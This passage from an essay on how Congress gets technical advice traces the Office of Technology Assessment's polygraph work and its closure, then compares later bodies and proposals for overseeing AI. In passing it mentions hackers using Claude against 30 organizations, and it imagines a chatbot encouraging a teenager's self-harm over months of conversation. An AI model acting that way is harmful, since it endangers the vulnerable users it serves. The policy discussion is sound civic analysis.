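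OTA had little freedom to warn about risks that no committee had asked about. Its second director, Russell Peterson, tried to set a broad agenda, but the board resisted and he lasted barely a year, according to the encyclopedia entry *Office of Technology Assessment*. His successor, John Gibbons, went back to answering committees' requests.

### From a polygraph study to a law

A polygraph records a person's breathing, sweating and blood pressure during questioning, and an examiner judges from these readings whether the person is lying. In March 1983 President Reagan signed a directive that would let federal agencies require polygraph tests in leak investigations. The Defense Department also wanted to test more of its staff. Representative Jack Brooks, who chaired the House Government Operations Committee, asked OTA whether the science supported such tests.

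OTA reviewed the existing research and published its answer that November in *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing*. It concluded that no single figure could describe the test's accuracy, which depended on how examiners used it. In investigations of particular crimes, polygraphs seemed to detect lies better than chance, though possibly with large error rates. For general screening of employees and job applicants, OTA found hardly any evidence that they worked.

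Screening would be unreliable even with a fairly accurate test, because most of the people tested are honest. Suppose that 10 of a company's 1,000 employees are thieves, and that a test flags 90 percent of thieves and 10 percent of honest people. It will flag 9 thieves and 99 honest employees, so only about one in twelve of the people flagged is a thief.

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 made much the same distinction as OTA. It barred most private employers from using polygraphs for screening, but allowed them to test employees whom they reasonably suspected of involvement in a particular theft or other loss. Supporters of the bill cited OTA's findings.

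Congress also had other reasons to act. Unions and civil-liberties groups had campaigned against polygraph tests for years, and members had introduced bills to restrict them before OTA's review. The law's exemptions had little scientific basis. It exempted government employers, even though Brooks had asked about federal tests. It also let some security firms and drug companies test applicants, although nothing in OTA's review suggested that polygraphs work better for those jobs than for others.

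OTA therefore deserves credit for answering the technical question reliably, and probably for some of the law's structure. But workers who had lost jobs over failed polygraph tests, and the groups that took up their complaints, did more to create demand for a law. They did not need to understand the physiology of lying to report that an employer had fired an honest person.

### Why Congress closed it

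The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) closed on September 29, 1995, after Republicans won control of Congress and promised to shrink the government. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, calls the office "a resounding success" and blames Speaker Newt Gingrich for its closure. But some complaints about OTA were older and came from Democrats too. In 1979 Senator Jim Sasser, a Democrat who oversaw its budget, said colleagues kept telling him it duplicated other agencies' studies. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, written as Republicans prepared to close OTA, points out that critics' objections closely resembled those raised before the office existed.

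Critics most often complained that OTA was slow. A full report could take 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a former Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, said reports often came well after Congress had decided. Supporters answered that OTA also gave briefings, testimony and short papers along the way. Its polygraph review came out eight months after Reagan's directive. Delay would matter more for AI. An 18-month study of frontier models that began in June 2025 would have appeared in December 2026, and its staff would have planned it before hackers used Claude to attack 30 organizations.

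The main argument against the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995 was that it duplicated other agencies' work. Representative Ron Packard said that the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), could do the same work, though he admitted that OTA had "good, solid professionals." Senator Daniel Inouye replied that GAO employed auditors and accountants, not scientists. *The OTA Legacy*, the office's own account, describes its analysis as deeper and more technical than that of either agency.

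Later events mostly support Inouye. Congress turned to the National Academies more often for a short time, then went back to its earlier habits. GAO produced 16 technology assessments from 2002 to 2019. That figure isn't directly comparable with OTA's 750 documents, many of which were short, but if other agencies had been doing the same work, closing OTA would have left a smaller gap. Congress may also have wanted less of this work than OTA supplied.

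The charge of bias is harder to judge. Democrats controlled the House until OTA's final year, so Republicans had some reason to suspect that its studies served the Democrats. In 1984 OTA published a study by the physicist Ashton Carter that cast doubt on Reagan's plan for a ballistic missile shield. Scientists from the missile-defense program and Los Alamos National Laboratory disputed the study's accuracy. The three analysts Gibbons chose to review it advised him not to withdraw it.

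The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, complained that all three were unsympathetic to missile defense. It also accused some of OTA's staff of wanting to discredit the plan, although in the same paper it praised the office's independence and called its quality control as careful as that of its sister agencies. Rush Holt, a physicist and former congressman, said in 2016 that OTA had simply seen that the technology would not work as claimed. The United States never built the space-based laser shield that Carter doubted, which suggests he was right on the main point. But a study can reach the right conclusion and still have poorly chosen reviewers. Senators who already distrusted OTA had no other way to judge the physics.

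### Auditors, fellows and closed forums

In 2019 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) set up a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team with 49 analysts and planned to expand it to 140. GAO works for Congress and is known for nonpartisan work. It has strong rights to see federal agencies' records but can rarely compel an AI company to share information. When GAO assessed generative AI in 2025, its analysts understood the technology well enough to ask for the right figures on energy and water use, but could not get them because companies generally did not disclose those details.

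The nonprofit TechCongress has also placed technologists in congressional offices as fellows since 2016, usually for a year. A fellow can explain a technical claim the same day and correct a speech before a senator gives it, which would have helped Senator Murphy in 2023. But members must ask who funds the fellows. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gives heavily to work on catastrophic AI risk, was funding AI fellows through the Horizon Institute. It later reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other companies had helped to fund another set of fellows. The foundation and the companies all had views on what Congress should do, though their funding does not prove that any fellow gave slanted advice.

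From September to December 2023, Senator Chuck Schumer and three colleagues held nine AI Insight Forums to educate the Senate. The first included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, the union leaders Liz Shuler and Randi Weingarten, the civil-rights leader Maya Wiley, and Tristan Harris. Harris's talk there may have inspired Murphy's chemistry post. The group was broader than the witnesses at the Senate's AI oversight hearings, about half of whom had current industry ties. But the forum was closed to the press and public, so outsiders could not correct anything the executives told senators.

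Harris said afterward that everyone present raised a hand when Schumer asked whether government needed to help regulate AI, according to Fox Business' *Tech ethics expert warns AI race will 'end in tragedy'*. He also said they had not discussed specific regulatory agencies. A company can agree that government should help regulate AI without accepting any particular rule. The forums led to a roadmap in May 2024 that called for at least $32 billion a year in non-defense spending on AI innovation and left most of the rules to Senate committees. Congress did not turn it into a comprehensive AI law.

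The House relied more on its own members. A bipartisan task force led by Jay Obernolte, who has a master's degree in AI, and Ted Lieu, who studied computer science, delivered its report in December 2024. Speaker Mike Johnson said it had given Congress a better understanding of AI, according to Leader Jeffries's office (2024). The task force was temporary, and Axios (2025) reported that Obernolte was soon pushing for a House select committee on AI.

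### Plans for the next Congress

Calls to revive OTA multiplied after Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026. In an article that month, Moran reported that six of the largest technology companies together employed one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress. In October the Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) argued that members should not have to rely only on a salesman to explain a technology's risks. A companion essay, *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), warned that a new office would last only if members wanted to use it.

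At the end of October, four Democrats and one Republican, Obernolte, announced a bill to create a Congressional Office of Technology (Office of Representative Don Beyer, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition*, 2026). It was the latest of several attempts (Will, *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*, 2026). Like the other pending bills, it will expire in early January unless it becomes law first.

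Congress could revive OTA by funding it and appointing a new board. It would not need a new authorizing law, because it stopped funding the office but never repealed the 1972 act. In 2019 the House tried to provide $6 million, but the final spending act left the money out.

In September, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Senate leaders to create a select committee, a special panel of members, that would begin work when the next Congress does. It would have bipartisan membership and leadership, subpoena power, and a duty to recommend legislation. Gallego wrote that Congress need not "resolve every disagreement among experts" before responding to AI (Senator Gallego's office, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*). Lieu privately suggested a similar panel to House Democratic leaders. Solender found that most sources thought the idea had wide support, though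 some members feared it would intrude on existing committees' subjects.

Other Democrats have since joined them. *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) reported Senator Ben Ray Luján's support in September. In November, Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) released a letter asking the party's leaders to consider the idea. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who was challenging Schumer for majority leader, proposed both a joint House-Senate committee and a new OTA. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) quotes a Schumer spokesperson who promised comprehensive AI legislation but did not mention a new committee.

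Schumer won, CBS News reported in *Schumer elected Senate majority leader, defeating progressive challenge from Van Hollen*. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House, was still undecided about a select committee in September. By early December, a month before the new Congress was to convene on January 3, 2027, neither leader had publicly committed to one.

### Eleven people at an AI summit

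OTA consulted organized interest groups more readily than ordinary people. Some critics said it never learned to draw on laypeople's informed views. One former employee called the charge "outrageous," but another, Fred Wood, admitted that participation was sometimes unbalanced. Citizens' panels, by contrast, are made up of laypeople who question experts.

In November 2023 Connected by Data, a British campaign group, ran a People's Panel on AI during the week of the government's AI Safety Summit. The Sortition Foundation, which recruits people by lottery, found 11 members who broadly reflected the population. They attended talks at the AI Fringe, a series of public events alongside the summit, questioned specialists, and worked out their views with professional facilitators. Their recommendations included a global body to govern AI, a larger role for citizens in British decisions about it,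 training for workers, and more openness from developers.

There is little sign that legislators used these recommendations. Parliament had not commissioned the panel, so no committee had to reply. The Cambridge panel on recombinant DNA was about the same size, but the city council had asked it a narrow question and was waiting for the answer. The British panel had days to work instead of months, and its recommendations were too general to put straight into a bill.

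Government backing does not help a panel that meets too late. Belgium brought together 60 randomly chosen residents over three weekends in early 2024, while it held the presidency of the Council of the European Union. Negotiators had already agreed on the main terms of the EU's AI Act in December 2023.

### How the bodies compare

| Body | Independence | Speed | Access to company information | Openness to lay concerns |
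|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTA | Board split evenly between parties | Months for a short review, often 18 months or more for a full report | Board could issue subpoenas | Mostly through organized groups |
| GAO's science team | Nonpartisan, works for Congress | Quick for short briefs, slow for full assessments | Mostly what companies volunteer | Limited, since it consults mainly specialists |
| Technologists in offices | Depends partly on who funds them | Same day | Whatever companies tell the office | Can see letters from voters |
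| AI Insight Forums | Four senators ran them | About eight months from first meeting to roadmap | Whatever executives chose to say | Union and civil-rights leaders, but no public access |
| Proposed select committee | Members of both parties | Fast for hearings, slower for laws | Subpoenas | Could invite lay witnesses |
| Citizens' panel | No stake in the industry, but organizers choose the speakers | Days to months | None, unless a government grants it | High |

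Access to company information may matter most for frontier AI, as METR's limited access to OpenAI suggests. A revived OTA could get more access under the old act, which lets a majority of its board demand documents and testimony. But the act bars OTA from running laboratories or test facilities, so it would probably have to hire a contractor or ask a federal agency to test a model.

### How the gate can return

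Independent advice does not guarantee that Congress will hear people without technical training. Suppose a mother writes to her representative that a chatbot encouraged her son to hurt himself over months of conversation. Under OTA's rules, a committee chair would normally have to ask for a study before its staff examined her claim. Staff might then turn the claim into something they knew how to measure, such as how often the model gives harmful answers to single questions. If the danger builds up over long conversations, that study could miss it even if done perfectly, and reviewers from the same field might not notice.

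In each of these bodies, someone decides whom to consult. Gibbons picked the reviewers of the missile study, Schumer and his colleagues decided who attended their forums, and the organizers of a citizens' panel choose its briefings. Those choices can exclude people as effectively as a literacy test, and they attract less attention because they look like routine administration.

Congress could make the choices easier to challenge. It could publish reviewers' names, funding and previous positions on the subject, and let the minority party request studies without going through the chair. It could also require staff to attach the original warning to their analysis, so that members can see what the analysis left out. These steps would take time, and slowness was already the most common complaint about OTA.

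Members would also have to read the results. The senior House Democrat who dismissed Coxon's warning hoped to leave the subject to a select committee. If many members did that, the committee and its staff would decide for most of the House which AI warnings deserved attention.
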